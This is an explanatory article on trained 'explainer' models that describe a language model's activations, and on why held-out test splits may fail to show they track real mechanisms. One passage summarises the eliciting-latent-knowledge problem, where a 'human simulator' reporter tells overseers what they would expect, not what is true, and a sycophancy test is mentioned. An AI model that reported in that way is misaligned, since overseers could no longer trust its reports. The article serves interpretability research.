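# Which held-out splits show that a trained explainer has learned a model's mechanism

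## Trained explainers and how they are scored

A trained explainer is a language model that researchers have taught to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside a language model, called the subject model. The subject model may be an unrelated system or the same one the explainer started from. The explainer takes a long list of numbers from inside the subject model and returns a sentence. The established techniques for interpreting these numbers are specialised and often take a lot of computation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these systems "activation verbalisers" and describes them as a growing family.

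Researchers train many explainers to reproduce the descriptions that an existing interpretability method gives of the subject model, using only the model's internal values as input. They then test the explainer on held-out cases. If it does well, it may have learned facts about the subject model's computation, or it may have learned how the method usually words its descriptions and which ones are most common.

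### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta and the model being explained in much of this work, has 32 layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. For the input "Paris is the capital of", layer 15 produces one vector for "Paris", another for "capital", and so on for the other tokens.

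At each token position, every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream, and $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ stands for its value at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of input $x$. If an early layer adds something at "Paris" that marks the word as a city, every later layer can use it.

A single entry of an activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that finds these directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list has its own direction, called an SAE feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions for the non-zero entries. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", and on little else, would be a feature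 for city names. One published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the length of the activation.

Because there are so many features, a language model writes the label for each one, a description such as "city names". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of text through their subject models and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short excerpts per feature, with the activating words marked, and had it write a label. It labelled one feature in layer 5 "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

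A label of this kind summarises the excerpts, so a different choice of excerpts gives a different label. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating excerpts lead to concise labels that don't fit the feature's weaker activations, while excerpts from the whole range can lead to labels too broad to mean much. Some labels are simply wrong. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label that 51 features share. When a language model wrote texts to fit that label, the feature was active on 2% of them. It was active on 100% of the texts written to fit "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", a description produced by the paper's own trained explainer. Pepper and colleagues chose this example for its contrast, but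 they report dozens of others with a similar gap.

### The training objective

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure that starts with a question $q$ about the subject model $\mathcal{M}$, such as which inputs activate direction $v$ at layer $\ell$. A training method $T$, which is an interpretability procedure outside the explainer, produces the label $T(\mathcal{M}, q)$. In this example, the label is "city names".

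The researchers now put the same question to the explainer. The words of the question go in as ordinary tokens. The vector $v$ goes in as one more token, in the place that a word's embedding (the vector that stands for the word at the model's entrance) would normally take. Where the two models use vectors of different lengths, a learned matrix converts one into the other. The explainer assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights so that the tokens of the label become more probable. Averaged over questions, the quantity to minimise is

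$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(E = T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the explainer, $E$ the explanation it outputs, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ the average over questions. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. If the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8, the example contributes $-\ln(0.5 \times 0.8)$, or about 0.92. Certainty about both words would bring the contribution to zero.

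This formula measures correctness only against the labels. An explainer minimizes the loss by matching the distribution of $T$'s labels for each question, including their errors. If the feature above were in the training set, answering "event listener" would increase the loss. Explainers can still end up more accurate than their labels. Pepper and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of noisy labels averages out the noise, much as a fitted line can lie closer to the truth than the points it was fitted to. That seems right for scattered errors, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake that $T$ makes consistently, because the explainer learns it as part of the pattern.

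Li and colleagues apply the formula to different choices of $T$. For features, they formally define $T$ as picking the description whose predicted activations correlate best with the true ones, although they trained on existing labels from Neuronpedia, a repository of feature labels. They also train explainers on activation patching and input ablation. In patching, $T$ runs the subject model on "Paris is the capital of", replaces activations at one token position with the corresponding ones from "Rome is the capital of", and records whether the prediction changes, say from France to Italy. In ablation, $T$ compares the answers to a multiple-choice question with and without an added line such as "Hint: A". Patching and ablation labels record the outcome of an experiment, which leaves much less room for error than summarizing excerpts does.

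Other explainers keep the same loss but change the rest of the setup. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train on about a million examples and add the vector $v$ to the explainer's residual stream after its second layer, scaled to the length of the activation $r$ already there. The sum is $r + (\|r\|/\|v\|)\,v$, so only the direction of $v$ matters. Their training answers come from knowledge of the source text: what the system prompt asked for, whether a review is positive, which tokens came just before. These answers don't rely on an interpretability method, so $T$ is in effect an answer key about the text. Pepper and colleagues leave the language model frozen and, in their simplest version, train only a function $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, which has 4,097 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) injects a feature's vector while the explainer completes the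 stem "The target concept is:".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduces a method that uses two models. One describes an activation in text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. After a warm start on text summaries, both train to make the rebuilt vector match the original. Unlike supervised training, this main stage uses no labels, so there is no labelling method to imitate, though the descriptions can still contain false details.

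### Four scores

Researchers score explainers in several ways, and a description can do well on one score and badly on another. Each of the four scores below compares something derived from the description with a reference.

| Score | Derived from the explainer's description | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | The description itself | The training method's label for the same vector |
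| Simulator score | Activations that a language model predicts for each token | The feature's true activations on the same text |
| Detection scoring | A language model's verdict on which texts activate the feature | Whether each text does activate it |
| Generation scoring | New texts that a language model writes to fit the description | The feature's activations on those new texts |

Li and colleagues use a judge that rates similarity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they report 81.25% agreement with human ratings. The training method's own label gets full marks by construction, so an explainer that corrects a bad label loses points. This score is therefore the closest to a direct measure of copying.

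The simulator score measures how well the description predicts the feature's activation. A language model reads the description and a text, then predicts how strongly the feature responds at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values, from −1 to 1. In Li and colleagues' notation, the true activation is the dot product $a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle$. The score doesn't directly use the feature's label, so a description that is better than the label can score higher. However, Li and colleagues trained their simulator on labels from Neuronpedia, which also supplied the explainer's training data, so descriptions worded like those labels may score higher than equally accurate ones worded differently.

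Detection scoring is less demanding, because the language model only has to sort whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that do not. In their comparison of labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind per feature and drew the activating ones evenly from weak to strong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports the result as the area under the classifier's curve, where 0.5 is chance, while Pepper and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall. A description can score well if it gives the right kind of context but the wrong token. Fuzzing is a stricter method that marks particular tokens and tests whether a language model can tell correct markings from incorrect ones.

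In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts from the description alone, and researchers run the subject model on them to check whether the feature activates. Pepper and colleagues report a hit rate, the share of generated texts with at least one non-zero activation, and coverage, the share of features that any generated text activates. They also explain why generation and detection scores can disagree. A broad description fits many of the contexts where a feature is active but is a poor guide for writing new ones, while a narrow description may reliably produce texts that activate the feature but miss other contexts where it is active.

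### What a vector carries and what it does

Simulator, detection and generation scores are better evidence than agreement with a label because they use the subject model's real activations. But they only test whether an explanation captures when a feature is active, which is why Paulo and colleagues call simulation, detection and similar scores "correlational".

An explanation can include claims about the information a vector carries (which facts can be recovered from it) and about its causal role (how the model's output would change if the vector changed). Pepper and colleagues use the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes with "Athens". If an explainer recovers "Plato" from an intermediate activation, that activation carries information about Plato. Testing whether the model used this information to produce "Athens"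 would require an intervention, such as replacing that part of the activation with the equivalent for another author and checking the answer.

A feature can also have a clear effect on a model's output even though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found such a feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words to do with reputation. Its detection score was 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring, which amplifies a feature while the subject model writes, then measures how much more probability a second model assigns to the description given the altered text than given normal text. Features with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure. A method that describes every feature by its inputs will make systematic errors on features like the reputation one, and training an explainer on the method's labels does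 nothing to correct them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation to test whether what it described affected the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the explanation's references to rabbits with references to mice, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched its rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the explanation described something the model uses, at least in that poem.

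Developers often avoid claiming that their explainers reveal a model's mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues write that activation oracles "trade mechanistic understanding" for a simpler question-and-answer interface. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which presents one explainer design for several families of subject model, says its output should be treated as "a representation readout rather than a causal or mechanistic explanation". Li and colleagues go further, arguing that their explainers draw on privileged access to their own internal mechanisms. Their patching task does ask about causes, but they add that such explanations need checking against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high. Even the claim that an explainer reads out what an activation represents needs evidence. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that explainers which answer questions mix what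 they read from the activation with what they already know, and Pepper and colleagues warn that trained explainers of either design, including their own, can learn plausible descriptions with no basis in the activation.

### Two hypotheses and five splits

Two hypotheses can explain a high score. Under method imitation, the explainer predicts the label the training method would give, even where that label is wrong. Under mechanism tracking, its answers change with the subject model's computation, even where the method's label does not. A real explainer may do some of each. The hypotheses predict the same answers wherever the label is right, so a test with only accurate labels cannot distinguish them, however large it is. A test also cannot distinguish them if it allows a shortcut, a way to score well without using the facts the test is supposed to measure.

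The usual safeguard is a held-out split, which keeps some class of items out of the training data. With held-out inputs, only the texts that produce the activations are new. Held-out features are directions whose labels the explainer never saw, usually from the same SAEs as the training features. Held-out layers are layers of the subject model that supplied no training data. Held-out subject models are networks whose activations were absent from the training data. With held-out explanation methods, the answers used for scoring come from a procedure other than $T$.

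## The shortcuts a split can leave open

In this section, an imitator is an explainer that fits the method-imitation hypothesis, and a tracker is one that fits mechanism tracking. Each of the five splits keeps something out of the explainer's training data, but an explainer may score well without it. A held-out score therefore supports mechanism tracking only to the extent that an imitator would have scored lower on the same items.

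### The criterion

A likelihood ratio puts this into numbers. If $R$ is the result of a test, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(R \mid \text{mechanism tracking})}{P(R \mid \text{method imitation})}$$

A reader can update on the result by multiplying the odds of tracking against imitation by $\Lambda$. Someone who starts at even odds and sees $\Lambda = 9$ should end at 9 to 1, a 90% probability of tracking. If $\Lambda = 1$, the odds don't change, even if the score was 99%.

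Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a case of a high score with a ratio near 1. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, and Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Testing him on new sums would not have exposed this, because the questioner's posture would still have cued the answers.

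A similar problem arises when T, the method that produced the training labels, also produces the test labels. Where T's label is right, an explainer that imitates T and one that tracks the model's mechanism are about equally likely to match it. Where the label is wrong, the imitator matches it and the tracker doesn't. A match therefore either leaves the odds roughly unchanged or favors imitation. If T is seldom wrong, each match barely changes the odds. If T is often wrong, a tracker scores lower, but a researcher who sees only the score can't tell a tracker that departs from bad labels from an imitator that copies T poorly.

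The problem is older than trained explainers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that predicts what a camera will show, and a "reporter" trained to answer questions about the scene, such as whether a diamond is safe. People supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to judge. A reporter can get these right by translating the predictor's own information (a "direct translator") or by working out what a person watching the video would conclude (a "human simulator"). According to *ELK Proposal*, both minimise the training loss. One contest strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* uses a pair of worlds with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a hacked camera hides its theft. The human simulator gives the same answers in both. Friedl et al. (2026) define the problem formally with causal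 influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables and an agent's decisions affect each other.

Šekrst and Geld propose that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and that the explainer's training must not have been able to adapt to the check. They are writing about natural language autoencoders, but T's labels fail the second condition for supervised explainers, because training rewards matching those labels.

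### Five shortcuts

The table gives an invented example of each shortcut.

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Label prior | Many labels in the test set are about computer code, so "code syntax" earns some credit whatever the vector is. |
| Lookup of the nearest training item | A new feature for capital cities points almost the same way as a training feature labelled "city names", and the explainer repeats that label. |
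| Text inversion | From an activation after "The Louvre is in", the explainer recovers the sentence and answers "France" from its own knowledge. |
| General knowledge of models | The explainer predicts that "Hint: A" changed the subject model's answer because models often follow hints. |
| T's systematic errors | T labels every feature that is active on semicolons "legal text", and the explainer learns to do the same. |

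Researchers can estimate how an imitator would score by building one and running it on the same items as the real explainer. The imitator can be an explainer trained without the vector, a lookup that returns the label of the nearest training feature, or a language model given only the text.

The label prior can be strong. Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of their adapter's improvement in loss to a single learned vector shared by every feature. Answers to yes-or-no questions have priors too. In the patching task of Li and colleagues, most patches leave the prediction unchanged, but patches at certain combinations of token and layer always change it. An explainer could do well by learning these combinations, so the researchers filtered the data to make the two answers about equally common and to avoid over-representing any one combination.

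Some of the regularity remained after the filtering. In the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt lists the permitted answers. Patching the token of the original answer in the second quarter of the layers changed the prediction in 1,266 of 1,318 cases, so an explainer that always answered "changed" for these patches would be right 96% of the time.

A habitual answer can also hide what an explainer has learned. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that activation oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance. Comparing the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" instead produced an area under the curve of 0.83. An explainer that tracks the model can therefore have low accuracy because it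 defaults to one answer, so the numerator of the ratio also depends on the metric.

For lookup, Li and colleagues built a baseline that compares a new vector $v$ with every training vector $v_i$ and returns the label of the one with the largest dot product:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{NN}}(v) = D\left(\arg\max_{v_i \in S_{\text{train}}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\right)$$

where $D$ maps a training feature to its label. This estimates how far an explainer could get by memorising the training set and interpolating. Plain memorisation is easier to catch. Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter with 16.8 million parameters whose loss was 0.64 on the training labels and 1.74 on held-out ones, and they describe it as having learned a lookup table. A nearest-neighbour answer is harder to rule out, because it also works on unseen features that lie close to seen ones.

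When a vector comes from a text the subject model has processed, an explainer can use text inversion, which means reconstructing the text and answering from it. An SAE feature's direction has no source text to recover. Bauer and colleagues call text inversion a confound because an explainer that uses it can match a hypothetical "true" oracle. Another group's paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), found that a model with only the text did about as well as the explainers or better on average. *Pando* (2026) describes a related problem, the "elicitation confounder", in which an evaluation credits interpretability with information that a researcher could have got by prompting the subject model.

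An explainer can predict much of a model's behaviour from general knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent predicts how a subject model would respond if the situation were different. Three agents scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with only the transcript, and none improved when also given an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The tools may still have returned true information about the activations, but these items could not show whether they did, because the agents could score just as well using only the transcript and their prior knowledge.

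Li and colleagues ran a comparable check on patching by retraining their explainers without the patched-in vector, giving them only the text, the token and the layer. The share of exactly correct answers fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.6% to 45.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the score did not require the vector. The explainers may still have used more than general knowledge, because each started as a copy of its subject model and could process the same text with much the same weights.

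### A worked example

T's systematic errors differ from the other shortcuts because they affect the answer key. In an invented example, T is right on 80 of 100 items. An imitator copies T's answer on 90% of items, and a tracker states the true fact on 90% of items. Both rates are the same whether T is right or wrong.

If T's labels are the answer key, the imitator scores 90%. The tracker matches T on 72 of the 80 items that T labels correctly. On the 20 items that T labels incorrectly, the tracker gives 18 true answers, which count as wrong, and two false answers, which count as right only if they repeat T's errors. The tracker therefore scores about 72%, and at most 74%.

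If the same answers to the same items are scored against the facts, the tracker scores 90%. The imitator gets 72 points from the items where T is right. On the other 20, it repeats 18 of T's errors and can gain at most two points, by differing from T and answering correctly.

| Items | Answer key | Imitator | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | T's labels | 90% | 72–74% |
| All 100 | The facts | 72–74% | 90% |
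| The 80 where T is right | Either one | 90% | 90% |
| The 20 where T is wrong | T's labels | 90% | 0–10% |
| The 20 where T is wrong | The facts | 0–10% | 90% |

The choice of test items and the choice of answer key are separate decisions. If T's labels are the key, the tracker never scores higher than the other explainer, whichever items the researcher picks, and its score drops on items where T fails. Testing on new features, a new layer or a new subject model doesn't change this if T labels the new items too. A key made of facts is also little use if T is right on every item, because both explainers then score 90%.

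Suppose an explainer gets 90 of the 100 right against the facts. If the items are independent and the imitator's expected score is 72%, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.90}{0.72}\right)^{90}\left(\frac{0.10}{0.28}\right)^{10} \approx 18{,}000$$

in favour of tracking. The same 90 points against T's labels would give about 18,000 to 1 in favour of imitation. Most of the information is in the items where T is wrong. A correct answer on an item drawn at random has a ratio of 0.90/0.72, or 1.25. On an item where T is known to be wrong, it has a ratio of at least 9, worth about ten correct answers on random items.

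These figures assume that the researcher knows how reliably each explainer copies or tracks, which nobody does in practice. Without that knowledge, a score of 72% against T's labels fits the tracker above and an imitator that copies T on 72% of items equally well, so the ratio ends up near 1. An imitator that copies T perfectly scores 80% against the facts, and one that copies less reliably scores lower. A true accuracy clearly above 80% would therefore rule out pure imitation at any rate of copying.

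The example also depends on T's errors being predictable from the explainer's input. If the errors are random, training may average them out, and an explainer trained on T's labels could look much like a tracker.

Li and colleagues' results show a mild version of the reversal. An explainer that perfectly imitated the Neuronpedia labels would get the same scores as the labels themselves. The judge gives the labels 100 by construction and the trained explainer 76.2, but on the simulator score the labels get 43.3 and the explainer 45.1. The explainer's lead is small, but an explainer that only copied the labels would not be expected to score higher than they do.

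Li and colleagues also examined 100 answers that the judge had scored zero. They traced 43.5% of these to noisy or incorrect labels and about 27% to plain errors by the explainer, with the rest due to the judge or to features that are almost never active. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label was about computational and algorithmic processes, so the explainer scored zero for describing it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

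### An exact answer key

An explainer can still take the other shortcuts when its answer key is perfect. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report values from their own computation, such as how strongly a particular neuron (a single unit inside a layer) responds to the word "hello" in a text. The researchers could read the correct values directly. The models' reports correlated highly with those values on unseen text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running, the reports tracked the new value no better than chance for neurons in late layers, at positions before the end of the text.

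Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass". A neuron's value depends on the text, so other activations carry information about it, and the model can base its report on those instead. But for some neurons in layer two, read near the end of the text, the reports did track the replaced values, with a correlation as high as 0.86.

They also trained models on a mixture of natural and replaced values. On held-out text, these models did about as well as the ordinary ones, sometimes slightly better. They did much better when the researchers replaced the value. Held-out text alone would hardly have separated the two kinds of model, even with an exact key. Tang and colleagues require high scores on both tests because a model that does well only on replaced values may detect that something is abnormal without being able to read the natural value. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models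 change during training, similarly recommends that interpretability research in general test explanations under shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts.

### When imitation is the aim

None of this matters much for some uses. If T is accurate but takes a lot of resources to run, a researcher may only want a way to get T's answers with fewer resources. Agreement with T on ordinary held-out items is then the right measure.

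Li and colleagues trained an explainer on only 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set. On held-out features, it reached 71% of its final judge score and 80% of its final simulator score. They present trained explainers as a "scalable complement" to existing methods, which is a weaker claim than saying that they recover the mechanism.

Agreement with an accurate method T also guarantees some accuracy about the facts. If T is right on a share $a$ of items and the explainer agrees with T on a share $s$, the explainer is right on a share of at least $a + s - 1$. For example, if T is right on 98% of items and the explainer agrees with it on 95%, the explainer is right on at least 93%, even if it only imitates T. This argument is strongest for patching and ablation, where predicting the label is nearly the same task as predicting the fact.

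A shortcut isn't necessarily a fault here if it keeps working where people use the explainer. But it may make the explainer unnecessary, because a language model given only the text is a cheaper substitute if it agrees with T equally often. The guarantee also applies only to the kind of items on which the researcher measured both T's accuracy and the explainer's agreement with T. If T's accuracy fell from 98% to 60% on features from another layer, an explainer that still agreed with T on 95% of them could be right on as few as 55%.

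## Scores obtained from label style alone

The label prior comes largely from how researchers produce labels. A language model writes all of them from the same instructions, so they tend to have similar lengths, similar opening words and recurring broad topics. Learning these regularities alone raises an explainer's score on held-out features.

Length is the simplest aspect of label style. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares groups of SAE features and finds that their average label length ranges only from 22.1 to 23.9 words. Yet the group with the longest labels scores 0.425 on the paper's measure of interpretability, while the group with the shortest scores 0.862.

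### One vector shared by every feature

Pepper and colleagues' method lets us see how much of the gain from training comes from something identical for every feature. They ask the frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the meaning of a placeholder word and replace the word's embedding with $f(h)$, where $h$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1 and $f$ is the trained function, which they call an adapter. They start the answer with `The meaning of [placeholder] is "`, and the model writes the rest.

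They compared several forms of $f$ on features from layer 19, using held-out features to measure the loss.

| Adapter | $f(h)$ | Trained parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $h$ | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only | $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scalar affine | $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Low-rank only, rank 4 | $UV^\top h + b$ | 37,000 | 2.002 |
| Scalar affine plus low-rank, rank 64 | $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 528,000 | 1.619 |
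| Full-rank | $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

In these formulas, $\alpha$ is a single number and the bias $b$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The matrix $V^\top$ maps $h$ to a vector whose length equals the rank, and $U$ builds a new vector from the result. $W$ can transform each direction differently.

The validation loss is an average per token, so 4.543 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each correct token, and 1.787 to about 17%. The best adapter reaches about 20%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore arrives with $b$:

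$$\frac{4.543 - 1.787}{4.834 - 1.619} = \frac{2.756}{3.215} \approx 0.86$$

Pepper and colleagues round the contribution of $b$ to "roughly 85%". The scale $\alpha$ contributes another 9% and the low-rank term 5%. Since $b$ doesn't depend on $h$, it is the same for a feature for city names as for a feature for semicolons. This suggests that most of what the adapter learned is label style.

Pepper and colleagues gave trained adapters a vector of zeros, for which $f(0) = b$, to see what the bias encodes. The adapter trained on the features in the table produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". One trained on labels from Goodfire, an interpretability company, produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and many of its other sampled outputs began with "The assistant is". An adapter trained on descriptions of Wikipedia topics produced "the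 Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". A zero vector has no direction to describe, so these are just plausible labels of the kind each adapter was trained on. Pepper and colleagues report no scores for them, so it is unclear how many points such an output would earn.

They also converted the Goodfire labels to capitals and trained a new scalar affine adapter on them. At test time they multiplied each vector by a factor before passing it to the adapter. When the factor is small, the adapter's output is mostly its bias $b$.

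| Factor | Answers in capitals | Hit rate in generation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

For the event-listener feature, a factor of 0.5 gave "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", which is typical Goodfire wording but gives little information about the feature. A factor of 1.3 gave "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5, the model stopped using capitals and described a preposition, "on" or "at", instead of the feature's meaning.

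Pepper and colleagues picked the best of six factors for each feature and rescored the chosen label on new texts. The adapter trained on labels in capitals had a hit rate of 60.7%, against 61.8% for the ordinary one. A complete change of style therefore barely affected accuracy, which supports their view that the bias sets the format while the vector supplies the content. But the poor results at 5.5 suggest that the two also depend on each other, because the frozen model uses the vector poorly without enough of the bias.

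### Why 85% of the loss is not 85% of the meaning

This dependence matters for the 85% figure because Pepper and colleagues added the bias to an adapter that already passed on the scaled vector. Their comparison did not include a bias-only adapter, $f(h) = b$. If such an adapter had a loss of 3.0, the bias alone would account for 57% of the total gain, and the rest would appear only when the model had both the bias and the vector.

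The published losses do put a limit on the missing number. Setting $UV^\top$ to zero in the rank-4 adapter without the $\alpha h$ term would turn it into the bias-only adapter, so a bias-only adapter should have a loss no lower than about 2.00, allowing for some noise in training. The best adapter has a loss of 1.62, so with the bias in place, the vector lowers the loss by at least 0.38 per token.

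That reduction of 0.38 per token is only 12% of the total gain, but it accumulates over a label, making a ten-token label about 46 times as probable. The loss rewards detail only weakly, since an adapter that receives four numbers instead of 4,096 achieves 88% of the best adapter's improvement.

The format of the labels explains much of this. Pepper and colleagues add a closing quotation mark and an end-of-answer marker to every label, so two of the tokens the adapter must predict are always the same. The probabilities below, for the label "references to city names", are invented.

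| Token | Before training | Style learned | Style and topic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| references | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| city | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| names | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| End-of-answer marker | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average loss | 4.34 | 1.86 | 1.09 |

In this example, learning the label style cuts the loss by 2.48, and learning that the label is about cities cuts it by a further 0.77. Style accounts for 76% of the total reduction, even though it carries no information about the feature.

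Pepper and colleagues' topic experiment is the best evidence against reading the 85% as a share of meaning. They ran prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, took the activation at layer 19, and subtracted the average over all topics. An adapter then described the resulting vectors for held-out topics. They used a separate text-embedding model to find the topic whose title and labels were closest to each description. The correct topic came first 82.9% of the time (recall@1), compared with 0.04% without training.

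A description that never changes always retrieves the same topic, so it can be right for at most one topic in the test set. Practically all of the 82.9% therefore requires the vector. Yet on this dataset, too, the bias accounts for most of the drop in loss, about 80% ($2.157/2.698$). Loss falls from 3.858 for the identity adapter to 3.523 with a scale and 1.366 with the bias, and the best adapter reaches 1.160.

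The topic result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features. The topic vectors come from prompts that name the topic, and Pepper and colleagues obtained the 82.9% with a full-rank adapter, which overfits badly on SAE features. Retrieval can also overstate how good the descriptions are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment by Chalnev in which explanations were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and matching worked, and simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better. Pepper and colleagues' test is somewhat harder to pass with a private code, because the embedding model that does the matching took no part in the training.

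Results on SAE features are more direct evidence that loss is a poor guide to label quality. On one set of features from Gemma-2-9B-IT, the adapter with a low-rank term had the lowest loss, 1.879, and a hit rate of 32.8%. The scalar affine adapter had a loss of 2.008 and a hit rate of 38.9%. Choosing by loss would have selected the adapter whose labels less often led to texts that activate the feature.

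### How judges and labels reward style

A judge that compares descriptions can still give credit for a vague answer, even though it doesn't count quotation marks. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each description against the label from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. The top grade is for "highly similar" descriptions, and the prompt includes the instruction "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5." In the prompt's examples, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 when the label is "references to music", and "mentions of dogs and cats" gets a 2 when the label is "references to farm animals".

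An explainer that always gives the same answer can accumulate partial credit. Suppose, using invented proportions, that 20% of labels are about programming and another 30% about other technical text. If "references to programming" earns a 4 on the programming labels, a 2 on the other technical ones and a 1 on everything else, its average is $0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25$, or 22.5 out of 100. Li and colleagues compare their explainer's score of 76.2 with a nearest-neighbour lookup, an untrained model and the labels themselves, but none of these baselines measures how much a fixed answer would earn.

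The check against human judgment doesn't settle this either. The 81.25% agreement comes from 100 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two predictions or called them equal, and it includes partial credit for near-agreement. Exact agreement was 64%. Comparing preferences tests only whether the judge ranks predictions sensibly, so a judge that added a quarter of a point to every score would get the same agreement.

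Generic labels add to the problem because they make vague answers correct. Fifty other features share the event-listener feature's label, but an explainer would gain little by repeating that exact label, since those 51 features are only about 0.1% of the tens of thousands with Goodfire labels. The larger effect probably comes from labels with slightly different wording, for which the same answer earns partial credit. Neuronpedia also has overly broad labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as web development instructions, but none of the texts that a language model wrote from that label activated it.

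Detection scoring can also favour a generic description. Pepper and colleagues looked for the features where detection and generation scores gave the most conflicting choices of best label. For one of them, "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" had a detection F1 of 0.95 and a generation hit rate of zero. "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code", meaning instructions that process several values at once, had an F1 of 0.17 and a hit rate of 100%. In 17 of the 20 most extreme cases for each adapter, the label that did best in detection came from a smaller scaling factor, where the bias has more influence. These cases were selected as outliers, but they show that a description close to the adapter's default can do very well in detection.

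Metrics based on shared words reward phrasing. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer has in common with the reference. On classification questions about Qwen3-4B activations, three trained explainers scored between 0.264 and 0.272, while two untrained methods scored about 0.11. On questions about facts, the trained explainers ranged from 0.129 to 0.233. They may have nearly tied on classification because all three had learned the expected form of the answer, which leaves little else to get right when the answer is a category. The paper's ablations also suggest that tuning the language model that writes the answers mainly improves how it handles the task, while the adapter that converts the activation provides the factual content.

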